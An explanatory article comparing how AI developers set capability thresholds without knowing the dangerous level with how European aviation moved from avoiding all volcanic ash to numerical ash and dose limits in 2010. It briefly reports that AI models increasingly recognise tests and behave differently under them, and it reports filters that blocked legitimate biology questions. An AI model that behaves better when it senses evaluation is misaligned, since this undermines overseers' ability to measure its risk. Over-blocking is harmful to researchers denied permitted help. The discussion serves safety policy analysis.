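# How to set capability thresholds for AI when the dangerous level is unknown

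## What is a capability threshold, and how does it resemble a dose limit?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which the model's developer has promised to add protections, hold back a release, pause training, or at least stop and review. The thresholds cover abilities that could help somebody cause a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Developers have published such thresholds since 2023, and some models have now reached them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation,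 which requires stronger protections.

Nobody knows how much capability it takes to cause a catastrophe. None has happened yet with an AI model's help, so developers have no past disasters from which to estimate the dangerous level, and they set the threshold by argument and guesswork. Other fields have had to set limits in much the same position. Aviation is the most instructive example. In April 2010, when ash from an Icelandic volcano was over Europe, regulators replaced the old rule of avoiding all ash with a limit in milligrams per cubic metre of air.

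### One threshold and its safeguards

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model therefore stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model.

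Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets out thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first, for example, concerns chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon of this kind that has serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises several safeguards for models at this level. Smaller programs called classifiers screen requests and answers and block dangerous exchanges, though vetted users can get exemptions. Testers inside and outside the company look for "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model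 without any safeguards.

Policy researchers call a promise of this form an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has a certain capability, then the developer will take a certain action. In Anthropic's example, the action is fairly concrete, but the capability has no unit of measurement. The example doesn't specify how many science graduates out of a hundred would have to succeed, who would otherwise have failed, before the help counted as significant. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

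### What the companies promised in Seoul

Thresholds became an international matter in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). The central clause commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (AGORA archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies also agreed to monitor how close their models come to those thresholds and to explain how they chose them. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. By the end of the summit, 27 nations had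 agreed to work towards shared thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024).

The clause is about intolerable *risk*, but signatories may define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can check whether a model has crossed it. Most chose capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the research non-profit METR, compared twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine.

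Developers set thresholds on capability rather than risk mostly for practical reasons. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which is closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate those quantities reliably for a frontier model. Developers can at least test a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, makes this case in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), but grants that capability is only "an indirect proxy for risk".

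### Dose, response and margin

Limits on a proxy are common in safety regulation, and toxicology has the clearest vocabulary for them. The dose-response relation describes how the harm from a hazard depends on how much of it reaches someone (or something). For many poisons, the dose-response curve starts out flat. The liver can clear an ordinary amount of the painkiller paracetamol, for example, and serious damage begins only when the intake exceeds the liver's capacity.

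For an airborne hazard, dose is concentration multiplied by exposure time. An aircraft that spends an hour in air containing 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre receives a dose of 7.2 gram-seconds per cubic metre (0.002 grams per cubic metre × 3,600 seconds). It would receive the same dose in half an hour at twice that concentration.

Anyone who sets a limit has to distinguish several quantities. The harmful level is the lowest dose that does damage, and it may be unknown. The proxy is what can be measured or forecast, such as the concentration of ash along a flight path. The action level is where the rule takes effect, and a careful regulator sets it below the lowest level thought dangerous. The margin is the gap between those two levels. It has to be wide enough to cover errors in the proxy, differences between engines, and ignorance about where harm begins.

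AI developers have found it hard to build in margins. Anthropic's original policy called for a "scaling buffer", a sixfold margin in the scale of training between the models it tested and the level it feared. In an October 2024 entry in its change log, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. The company judged the danger from this lapse minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. A more basic problem is that a margin requires a scale of measurement, and it is not obvious what it would mean to stay 20% below a threshold defined as "significantly help".

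Some hazards are risky at any dose. Radiation regulators, for example, generally assume that every increase in dose, however small, slightly raises the chance of cancer. Since no limit above zero can separate safe doses of such a hazard from unsafe ones, the limit marks how much harm people are prepared to accept.

For a single would-be attacker, AI capability plausibly has a safe level, because a model that offers no more than a search engine gives the attacker nothing new. Above that level, the risk could rise steeply. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapons project has ten steps that must all succeed. If the attacker has a 50% chance at each step, the whole project works about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it works about once in nine, and at 90% better than once in three. Real projects are messier (people retry the steps they fail), but the arithmetic shows how a steady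 rise in capability might look harmless for a long time and then quickly start to look dangerous.

Each person's curve is flat and then steep, but the total for a whole population may begin to rise almost from the start. The leading models have hundreds of millions of users, who differ enormously in skill and resources, and a few of them may already be one missing step away from success. In that case a capability threshold marks a tolerable amount of risk, and at present the developer decides what is tolerable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, notes that no established mechanism exists for checking such decisions before a release.

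### Acting too early and acting too late

A limit set without knowing the dangerous level can be too strict or too loose. If the ash limit is too strict, airlines cancel flights that would have landed safely, and if it is too loose, an aircraft may lose its engines. Similarly, an AI developer that acts too early withholds useful help from people who meant no harm, while one that acts too late gives a dangerous ability to someone who will use it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

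Excessive caution has real drawbacks, which are easy to underrate when the alternative is a catastrophe. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The company had therefore judged that most of what the filters stopped did not need to be blocked.

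Still, one error is usually worse than the other. Let *C* be the cost of the safeguards, *H* the harm they would prevent if the model is dangerous, and *p* the probability that it is. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile on average when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm is a thousand times the cost, the safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above one in a thousand.

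This is the case for acting on suspicion, as several developers did in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, they applied heightened safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models to be over a threshold. The calculation has limited weight, though, because it assumes that the safeguards work and depends on *p* and *H*, which nobody knows. With a large enough *H*, it can justify any precaution against any model, even a weak one.

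A wrongly blocked question is also easier to notice than a threshold that is too high. A biologist whose question the filter blocks will complain the same day, but nobody complains about the threshold until something goes wrong.

### Ash and AI side by side

The parts of the ash problem correspond to parts of the AI problem as follows.

| Part of the problem | Volcanic ash | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit is stated in | Ash concentration | Model capability |
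| Exposure | Time in the cloud | Access and use |
| The harm of real concern | Engine damage | Social harm |
| Advance warning | Forecast of the cloud | Evaluation of the model |

People who set AI thresholds most often neglect the exposure row. To work out how much ash the engines will take in, a pilot needs to know both the concentration and how long the flight will be in the cloud. Similarly, the danger from a given capability depends on the release condition, meaning whether the model is open to internal staff, to vetted users, to the public through an interface, or to anyone with the weights. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that capability thresholds used alone may not account for how people will use a system after its release. Unlike a dose of ash, however, the danger can't be calculated by multiplying capability by exposure. Half the concentration for twice the time gives the same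 dose, but a million people with a weak model are not equivalent to one person with a strong one.

The comparison with volcanic ash is weaker in other ways. Ash does not adapt to forecasts, but people who want to misuse a model keep looking for ways around its safeguards, and Anthropic declines to guarantee its own protections against what it calls "continually adaptive attackers". The model may adapt too. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. While a weather forecast can err in either direction, an evaluation of a model that recognises the test may err mainly by making the model look safer than it is.

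Engineers can also run an engine on a test stand, feed it ash until it fails, and take it apart to see what happened. This gives them data on the upper part of the dose-response curve. AI evaluators cannot test a society until it fails, so they have to use substitutes, such as novices attempting harmless laboratory work or models attacking simulated networks. These tests provide no data on the part of the curve where catastrophes occur.

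The loss of an airliner is terrible, but the damage does not spread to other aircraft, and investigators can learn from the accident before the next flight. An engineered pathogen spreads from person to person, and a thief can copy stolen model weights any number of times. So the method that made aviation safe, studying each accident and correcting its cause, may not be available for the worst AI harms.

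*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports a discussion that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened at the 2025 Paris summit, where some specialists doubted that aviation is a useful guide at all. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants thought a comparable figure would be hard to set for AI because frontier models are new, general-purpose and constantly changing, and have little history of incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

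The doubt is fair for the one-in-a-billion figure, which makes sense for machines with well-understood failures and long service records. It applies less to the ash limit. In April 2010 regulators had only scattered evidence of how thin ash affects jet engines, but they had to set a number anyway because much of Europe's air traffic was grounded.

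## How did aviation go from avoiding all volcanic ash to a numerical limit?

Most of that scattered evidence came from aircraft that had flown into thick ash by accident. Volcanic ash is a mixture of glass fragments, minerals and powdered rock, in pieces up to 2 millimetres across, and the finest can stay in the air for weeks. *Ash and Aviation in Europe* (Reichardt, 2018) puts its melting point at around 1,100°C, while a commercial jet engine runs at around 1,400°C. The ash therefore melts in the combustion chamber and solidifies on the engine's blades. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this glassy deposit disturbs the airflow and blocks the small holes that let cooling air through the blades, so the engine may overheat. The hard particles also wear away the fan blades.

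At cruising thrust, a jet engine's turbine is far hotter than the melting point of volcanic ash, so the ash melts and sticks to it. Pilots naturally respond to a failing engine by adding power and climbing away, but this makes the damage worse. Idling cools the engine, and much of the deposit drops off.

### The encounters of 1982 and 1989

In the summer of 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped near Jakarta. Investigators found that the aircraft had flown through ash from Mount Galunggung in Indonesia. The crew had seen a blue glow on the windscreen and smelled sulphur, but their weather radar showed a clear sky because it detects moisture and volcanic ash is dry. The engines restarted about 12 minutes later, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta with a windscreen that looked sandblasted. Investigators believed the engines had cooled during the descent until enough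 of the solid ash shattered and came off.

On 15 December 1989, a KLM 747 flew into ash from Mount Redoubt in Alaska. The crew increased power to try to escape the cloud, but all four engines failed. They recovered enough thrust to make an emergency landing at Anchorage.

By 2010, the UK's aviation safety regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), had ten serious ash incidents on record. All four engines shut down in only two of them. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots, gives a wider count in *Flight operations in the presence of volcanic contamination* (2011). Between 1980 and 2005, ash damaged more than 100 jet aircraft, and repairs cost over $250 million. Seven of the encounters caused temporary engine failure, and three of the aircraft temporarily lost all power. Nobody died in any of these incidents.

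Ed Pooley, an air safety consultant quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, puts the density of ash in the Indonesian and Alaskan encounters at about 2 grams per cubic metre, a thousand times the limit that Europe later adopted. The two encounters showed that very thick ash stops engines, but not how thin ash has to be before it is harmless. Distance from the volcano did not guarantee safety either. Reichardt mentions an aircraft that lost power in one engine over Texas in 1989, in ash that had drifted 5,400 kilometres from Mount Redoubt.

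### A rule that cost little

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, advised operators to stay out of ash altogether. *The European Volcanic Ash Crisis* (Alemanno, 2010) quotes the 2007 ICAO manual's advice, which ends "regardless of ash concentration — AVOID AVOID AVOID".

ICAO recommended zero tolerance, a rule that forbids any detectable amount of a hazard, because it had no numerical limit to use instead, rather than because it believed every trace of ash endangers an aircraft. In the same passage, it acknowledged that nobody had agreed on a hazardous concentration, and that any such value would depend on how long the engines were in the ash and how hard they were running. The engine manufacturers had no limit either. During the crisis, the CAA (2010) summarised their guidance as no exposure to ash at all.

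For many years, avoiding all ash cost airlines little. Volcanoes erupt more than once a week on average, but most eruptions affect regions with light air traffic, according to the CAA's *A history of ash and aviation*. Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres track the clouds, and airlines use some extra fuel to fly around them. The centres did not need to forecast how thick the ash was, and most of their computer models only showed whether ash was present.

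Volcanologists who met in Tenerife in June 2010 recalled, in Cities on Volcanoes 6's *Forum on the “Assessment of volcanic ash threat”* (2010), that scientists had repeatedly asked airlines and manufacturers for quantitative criteria, most recently in March 2010, a month before the crisis. Twenty years earlier, others had turned down proposals to measure ash plumes from the air as "too expensive". That was understandable when avoiding ash required only a few detours, but it meant that nobody paid for the research until avoiding all ash had become expensive, and by then there were only days to do it.

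Avoiding all ash became expensive when ash covered some of the busiest airspace in the world and the weather kept it there. In a CAA (2010) statement on 21 April, the CAA's chief executive, Andrew Haines, pointed out that ICAO's guidance had assumed there would always be clear routes around a cloud. There was no room for such routes over Europe.

Pooley notes that ICAO's text was a recommendation, not a binding rule. This made little difference in practice because air traffic controllers must not direct flights into a known hazard. Once forecasters put ash on the map, controllers stopped clearing aircraft to fly there. Each European state also controls its own airspace, and Alemanno argues that none could be the first to depart from the ICAO guidance on its own.

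### Six days in April 2010

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began erupting on 20 March 2010, at first with streams of lava. On 14 April, a much more violent eruption began under its ice cap. Meltwater shattered the magma into fine ash, and the wind carried the plume south-east towards Europe. The fullest account of what followed is the CAA's briefing of May 2010, which it later released on request (CAA, 2016).

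The ash reached Scottish airspace early on Thursday 15 April. NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider, stopped clearing flights into contaminated airspace from noon, at first for six hours. Six ground-based lidars, which detect airborne particles with laser light, found ash overhead, and a Dornier 228 research aircraft took off to sample it. Five Finnish air force F-18 jets flew that day from a base north of Helsinki. Inspectors then found what appeared to be severe ash damage in some of their engines, FlightGlobal reported.

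On Friday the plume rose to 30,000 feet. The CAA set up international teleconferences with almost 100 organisations, including engine and aircraft manufacturers, weather scientists, airlines and other regulators. It wanted to know whether flying in slightly more ash than ICAO's guidance allowed would be an acceptable risk. It also met the airlines that afternoon.

The first teleconference took place on Saturday 17 April. The forecast showed no improvement, and an operator in Penzance, in far south-west England, found ash on an aircraft after it landed. The closure peaked that weekend, when 17 EU countries had shut their airspace completely and two had shut part of it. Six countries outside the EU had also shut theirs.

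During Sunday's call, the engine manufacturers asked for more data on how much ash an aircraft would meet. To help provide it, the Dornier flew ahead of a British Airways jet carrying no passengers and measured the ash along the jet's path. Engineers examined the engines of test aircraft before and after each flight, looking for a link between ash density and damage. KLM, Lufthansa, Air France and Airbus also made test flights, and none reported any harm.

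A handful of uneventful flights is weak evidence of safety. Ásgeir Pálsson, the head of Iceland's air traffic control provider, suggested to Flight International that "random test flights achieve nothing". Ash lies in uneven layers, so an aircraft may return with a clean engine only because it missed the thick parts. The Dornier did find ash in some sectors at levels that would have endangered a flight. Michael Fabian, a professor of mechanical engineering, told FlightGlobal that damage might also accumulate and be hard to detect.

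On Monday 19 April, Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, held a conference call. EUROCONTROL (2010) described the first closures as prudent but concluded that it was time to permit flights where they were safe. That afternoon, European transport ministers adopted Eurocontrol's proposal to divide the sky into a no-fly zone around the densest ash, a zone where national authorities could allow flights despite some ash, and an unrestricted zone with no ash. Meanwhile, the CAA's third teleconference ended without agreement among the manufacturers, so the ministers had adopted the zones before the manufacturers had accepted a numerical limit for ash.

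By 4:45 pm on Tuesday, the main manufacturers had agreed to revised guidance. The CAA's board met in emergency session at 5:30 pm and adopted 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air as the acceptable limit. Nine engine manufacturers publicly supported it. UK airspace, closed since noon on the 15th, reopened at 10 pm (AIN (2010), an aviation news service, gives the same hours). Three of the first flights into Heathrow reported a smell of sulphur, which suggested that they had passed through or near ash.

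The Met Office (2010), the UK's weather service, announced the same day that the volcano was still erupting and that the wind was still blowing ash towards Britain. The volcano's ash output had fallen since Sunday evening, according to *Comparing Two Independent Satellite-Based Algorithms for Detecting and Tracking Ash Clouds*, but under zero tolerance the remaining ash would still have been a reason to ground aircraft. On 22 April, Europe had 27,284 flights, compared with about 28,600 two weeks earlier.

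### What the closure cost

Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights, and about ten million passengers could not travel. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents the airlines, calculated that they lost $1.8 billion while their aircraft were grounded. Reichardt gives the loss as €1.3 billion, about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time.

Estimates of the wider damage are larger and less certain. The consultancy Oxford Economics put the worldwide loss at €3.75 billion, according to Reichardt. Chatham House's *Preparing for High-impact, Low-probability Events* gives a rough figure of 0.05% of the EU's economic output for the year, or about €6 billion, which is plausible only as an order of magnitude. The think tank took an estimate of what the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, had cost East Asia and divided it by eight, reasoning that the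 ash disruption was much shorter and hurt tourism about half as much.

None of these figures includes the benefit of the closure, which depends on how likely an accident would otherwise have been. William Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, did not think the authorities had overreacted, given what the industry knew. He said the alternative might have been "trawling the North Atlantic for flight recorders". But he also thought the no-fly zones would have been far smaller if even a rough figure for a safe ash concentration had existed beforehand.

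### From 2 milligrams to 4

In the first version of the limit, Eurocontrol added a buffer of 60 nautical miles (111 kilometres) around the zone where the forecast exceeded 2 milligrams. Airlines could fly in concentrations between 0.2 and 2 milligrams if they assessed the risks themselves and inspected their aircraft for damage, and air with less than 0.2 milligrams counted as ash-free.

The ash soon returned, and between 3 and 5 May it exceeded the limit over parts of the UK, closing airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Airports then closed in southern Europe, including seven in Spain on 9 May. On 10 May, after studying the data for two more weeks, the CAA removed the buffer. On 17 May, a no-fly zone covered Heathrow, Gatwick and London City airports. According to the Tenerife forum, the CAA raised the no-fly threshold from 2 milligrams to 4 from the same day.

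Ireland's regulator made the same change. Flight International reported that the CAA had derived the new limit with the manufacturers and the US aviation regulator. Concentrations between 2 and 4 milligrams now formed a "time-limited zone", where each airline had to agree with the manufacturers on how long its aircraft could stay. This brought exposure time into the rule, as ICAO's manual had implied it should. In ESA's *Experts gather as volcanic dust settles*, a manager at the French ash advisory centre said that ten minutes in thick ash could be equivalent to six hours in thin ash.

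Regulators had removed the buffer and doubled the limit within a month of setting them. They could cite the absence of reported engine damage since 20 April, but airlines had been avoiding air with a forecast above 2 milligrams, so that record was mostly evidence about thinner ash. It is also unclear whether forecasts could distinguish 2 milligrams from 4. The volcanologists in Tenerife thought no model could, mainly because nobody can accurately measure how much ash a volcano is emitting. IFALPA mentions an error of a factor of ten in either direction, which would put the actual concentration for a forecast of 2 milligrams anywhere from 0.2 to 20.

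### Safety cases and Grímsvötn

By 2011, a UK airline could fly above the line, in ash of more than 2 milligrams or even more than 4, if the CAA accepted its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. According to the CAA, the airline must show that it understands the hazard and its own limitations, and that it has sound procedures for flying in ash. These may include extra crew training, more frequent inspections and instructions for pilots who run into trouble. The manufacturers advise on how much ash their engines can take.

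| Forecast ash (mg per cubic metre) | 20 April 2010 | From 17 May 2010 | UK rules in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Normal flying | Normal flying | Normal flying |
| 0.2 to 2 | Flying with inspections | Flying with more frequent inspections | Flying without a safety case |
| 2 to 4 | No flying | Flying for a limited time | Flying with an accepted safety case |
| Above 4 | No flying | No flying | Flying with an accepted safety case |

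The numbers stayed, but they now marked the ash level at which an airline had to start proving that it could fly safely, rather than the level at which flying had to stop. This is closer to how AI capability thresholds work.

Europe tested the new system on 13 and 14 April 2011, when 77 airlines took part in a simulated eruption of Grímsvötn, another Icelandic volcano. In the simulation, 77% of scheduled flights would have taken off, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *ICAO Exercise Shows Better Readiness for Ash Cloud* (2011). FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol admitted countries were still applying the revised procedures differently.

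Grímsvötn actually erupted the following month. It was Iceland's largest eruption since 1918, with about three times as much ash as Eyjafjallajökull and a plume twice as high. Yet airlines cancelled only about 900 (1%) of the 90,000 flights scheduled in Europe between 23 and 25 May.

The new rules probably account for only part of the improvement. The disruption lasted a few days and affected much less UK airspace than in 2010, so differences in the wind and the eruption may explain much of it. The simulations shown at the Tenerife forum are a fairer test, because they kept the eruption the same and changed only the rule. They suggested that applying the May 2010 limits that April would have closed a much smaller area for a shorter time. Neither result is evidence that the limits were safe, because a rule allowing flight through any amount of ash would have produced even fewer cancellations.

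### Was the regulator pushed?

According to the volcanologists' summary, the authorities relaxed zero tolerance after several monitoring flights "and because of the pressure of the airlines". IFALPA writes that ministers accepted 2 milligrams under the pressure of devastating economic consequences. Haines had rejected this account the day after UK airspace reopened, saying that "far from being pushed into decisions by airlines or Europe", the CAA had led the way and achieved in 96 hours what often takes years.

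The airlines put pressure on the authorities. IATA complained that airlines were losing $250 million a day. After three days of closures, Alemanno reports, all the major airlines were loudly accusing the authorities of being too cautious. Critics dismissed the forecasts as "theoretical" because they came from a computer model first developed to track radioactive fallout from Chernobyl. An airline association later said its members had "lost confidence" in London's ash forecasts (FlightGlobal).

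It is harder to say whether all this changed the decision. Some of the chronology supports Haines. The CAA began organising its teleconferences on 16 April, a day after the closure and before the airlines' campaign peaked. It then waited for the manufacturers through three inconclusive calls. The new European zones took effect at 6 am on 20 April, but the CAA did not fully reopen UK airspace until that night, when it had the manufacturers' agreement. A regulator that had simply given in to the airlines would have had little reason to wait. Two weeks later, the CAA's new limit closed Scottish airports.

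But other parts of the chronology are harder to reconcile with his view. Scientists had asked for a number for years without getting one, and aviation then produced one within a week of the first closures. The second number came just as a no-fly zone reached Heathrow. The same ash over an empty stretch of ocean probably would not have led to either decision so quickly.

The manufacturers' role was also less straightforward than Haines suggested. They knew more than anyone about their engines, but they had reason to accommodate the airlines, which were their customers, as well as reason to be careful, because a crash could damage their reputations. Dieter Kaden, of Germany's air traffic control provider, complained to Flight International that manufacturers were still withdrawing warranties and insurance from engines on aircraft that flew close to ash. If he was right, at least some of them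 were reluctant to pay for damage in conditions close to those they had publicly called safe.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Economic pressure probably explains why regulators sought a number that week and why they had so little time to find it. The number itself came from the manufacturers' judgement, and Haines may be right that no airline dictated it. But his "robust scientific evidence" consisted of a few days of measurements, some test flights and the record of past incidents. Nobody had time to run engines in different concentrations of ash, and researchers did so only later.

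Within days, Alemanno also asked, in *The European Regulatory Response to the Volcanic Ash Crisis* (2010), how anyone could explain the move to a new safety threshold only five days after the event, and whether the safe level had ever been zero. The CAA more or less agreed on the second point, conceding in its own briefing that zero tolerance "was not based on hard scientific evidence". In July 2011 the pilots' federation accepted that zero tolerance was probably no longer realistic, but held that nobody had yet demonstrated a scientific basis for the new limit of 2 milligrams.

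## Was the ash limit set in the right place?

Much of the engine evidence behind the limit came from a single chart, which the engine manufacturer Rolls-Royce drew up during the crisis. The "Safe-to-Fly" chart, as it became known, plotted past encounters by ash concentration and guided decisions on how airlines could use the Met Office's ash forecasts. It placed both the British Airways encounter of 1982 and the KLM encounter of 1989 at about 2,000 milligrams per cubic metre, a thousand times the new limit.

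Both points were probably in the wrong place. *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding* (Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack, 2016) concluded that about 200 milligrams was more plausible for each flight. The 2010 figure came from calculations of how fast the ash had worn away the compressor and built up in the turbine. According to *The Impact Volcanic Ash has on Jet Engines* (Clarkson, 2013), the team checked that figure using better data on how much ash sticks inside a turbine, and compared how quickly the engines had failed with test-stand results. They also considered how thick the ash from an eruption of that size usually is 100 to 200 kilometres from the volcano, and how far people can see through ash.

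So the margin was a factor of a hundred, not a thousand. That is still wide, although ash may damage engines at concentrations much lower than those needed to stop all four.

### Why time matters

A limit on concentration alone treats one minute in the ash the same as three hours. Prata, Dacre and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating and communicating ensemble-based volcanic ash dosage and concentration risk for aviation*, point out that such a limit may allow a long flight through thin ash that damages an engine, and may forbid a quick crossing of thicker ash that would do no damage. Dose, which is concentration added up over the time of exposure, is a better guide because it is proportional to the mass of ash that enters the engine's core.

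The European forecasts made the mismatch worse, because they gave *peak* concentrations. The London centre's model averages the ash over areas about 40 kilometres across and misses thin, dense layers, so forecasters multiply its results by ten to estimate the peaks. But the amount of ash an aircraft collects depends on the average concentration along its path, and much of the air inside a 2-milligram contour may contain no ash.

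Forecasting the peak makes sense if a short burst of thick ash can stop an engine. Prata, Kristiansen and colleagues wrote in *Ash Metrics for European and Trans-Atlantic Air Routes During the Eyjafjallajökull Eruption* that nobody knew whether engines fail because of the total mass of ash they take in or the rate at which they take it in. If the rate matters, a dose limit also needs a ceiling on concentration, which Rolls-Royce's later proposal includes.

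### A chart with 24 events

In 2012 Clarkson proposed a chart of ash concentration against length of exposure. Clarkson and Simpson's *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions* describes the version Rolls-Royce had reached by the end of 2016. Both axes are logarithmic, so the chart can show exposures from seconds to months, and points with the same dose lie on a diagonal line.

Two catalogues, covering 1975 to 2008 and 2010 to 2014, list about 239 encounters between aircraft and ash. Clarkson and Simpson suspect that at least half of all encounters go unreported. The reported ones rarely provide enough information to estimate both the ash concentration and how long the engines were exposed. The chart has only 24 events, 15 involving volcanic ash and nine involving sand or dust. Many are engine tests that Rolls-Royce added to the few usable encounters. The sand and dust events were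 included because the material contained glass, melted at temperatures similar to volcanic ash or did comparable damage.

Clarkson and Simpson sort the damage into four classes. "Negligible" damage has no real effect on the engine. "Long term" damage raises fuel consumption or shortens the life of some parts, but the airline can put off the repair for many flights. "Exigent" damage needs immediate attention and may mean taking the engine off the aircraft. Long term and exigent damage cost money but don't endanger the flight. "Safety implications" covers a serious loss of safety margin before the aircraft lands, typically because an engine has lost thrust or is likely to.

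Eight of the 24 events had confirmed or possible safety implications. Clarkson and Simpson drew a line of constant dose a little below the lowest plausible dose among them, at 6 gram-seconds per cubic metre. An aircraft reaches that dose after 50 minutes at 2 milligrams per cubic metre (0.002 grams × 3,000 seconds) or 20 minutes at 5 milligrams. They left this margin because the events involved older engines, and the ash and flying conditions may not have been the worst possible.

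This is an engineering judgement, not a statistical estimate. Clarkson and Simpson tried to model the chance of damage at each dose statistically, but there were too few events for the model to support aviation decisions. The 24 encounters are also far from a random sample. An encounter is more likely to be well recorded if it damaged the aircraft or if engineers had planned it as a test, so the chart probably has too few flights on which nothing happened.

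### Why thin ash is safer than its dose suggests

There were also nine events above the line without safety implications. All nine happened at concentrations well under 100 milligrams, which suggested that engines can tolerate a larger dose if it arrives slowly.

To explain this, Clarkson and Simpson looked at which part of the engine fails first. In most engines it is the compressor, which can surge when the airflow through it breaks down. Molten ash sticks to the nozzle guide vanes, the fixed blades that direct hot gas into the turbine, and narrows the gaps between them. The compressor then works against a higher pressure until it surges. But the ash also slowly sheds from the vanes. Some Rolls-Royce engines from the 1980s encounters kept running, or restarted, once in clean air, and engineers could estimate how much ash was left after about 30 minutes, 4 hours and 16 hours at high power.

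Their model has one term for build-up and one for shedding. If *m* is the mass of the deposit and *c* the concentration of ash, the deposit changes at the rate

*dm/dt* = *ac* − *λm*

where *a* depends on the airflow and on the share of the ash that sticks, and *λ* is the shedding rate. If the vanes start clean, the solution is

*m*(*t*) = (*ac*/*λ*)(1 − *e*^(−*λt*))

The deposit grows quickly at first and then levels off at *ac*/*λ*, when ash falls away as fast as it arrives. In thick ash, that level is so high that the engine surges long before the deposit reaches it. In thin enough ash, the deposit levels off before it is large enough to cause a surge.

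A concentration *c\** separates the two cases. In very thick ash, the equation gives a surge dose of about *c\**/*λ*, whatever the concentration, because the deposits have no time to shed. At twice *c\** the engine can take 1.4 times that dose, and at 1.1 times *c\** it can take 2.6 times as much. At *c\** or below, deposits alone never make it surge. The tolerable dose is still finite because ash keeps wearing away the compressor blades, but that takes far longer.

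In the same work, Clarkson and Simpson call the usual explanation of how the 1982 and 1989 engines restarted, that the deposit cracked off as they cooled, "very questionable". Photographs of engines that shut down and never restarted show that very little ash had fallen off, even from one that had turned in cold air for about half an hour. They think the engines restarted because the aircraft had descended into denser air, and enough of it got past the deposit to keep the flame steady.

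### From 6 to 15

For a typical modern engine under pessimistic assumptions, the model gave a tolerable dose of about 15 gram-seconds per cubic metre at an ash concentration of 5 milligrams per cubic metre, and a higher dose in thinner ash. Clarkson and Simpson propose using 15 for all concentrations between 0.2 and 5 milligrams, treating 5 as a no-fly boundary and ignoring exposure below 0.2. The dose carries over from one flight to the next until someone inspects the engine.

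| Actual ash concentration (mg per cubic metre) | Time to reach a dose of 6 | Time to reach a dose of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 20 hours 50 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 2 | 50 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 4 | 25 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

Rolls-Royce has published nearly the same figure as guidance for its own engines. At ash concentrations of up to 4 milligrams per cubic metre, the engines should keep their safety margins for doses of up to 14.4 gram-seconds per cubic metre, which is one hour at 4 milligrams or two hours at 2.

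By these figures, the April 2010 limit of 2 milligrams was reasonable and on the cautious side. Encounters rarely last more than a few tens of minutes, so a single flight at 2 milligrams would usually have stayed below even the stricter dose of 6. The May limit of 4 milligrams is harder to judge. At that level, an engine would reach the earlier dose figure in 25 minutes and the later one in an hour, so the limit's safety depended heavily on the flight times that airlines agreed with the manufacturers. Neither limit counted the dose that an engine built up over several flights, although the inspections would have caught some of the damage.

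There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 15. The model agrees well with the chart, since only two of the events with negligible or long-term damage now fall in the danger zone. But the people who built it already had the chart, and they used one of its events to draw the zone's upper boundary. Rolls-Royce keeps many of the model's parameters confidential, so outsiders can't easily check them, and other companies' engines may behave differently.

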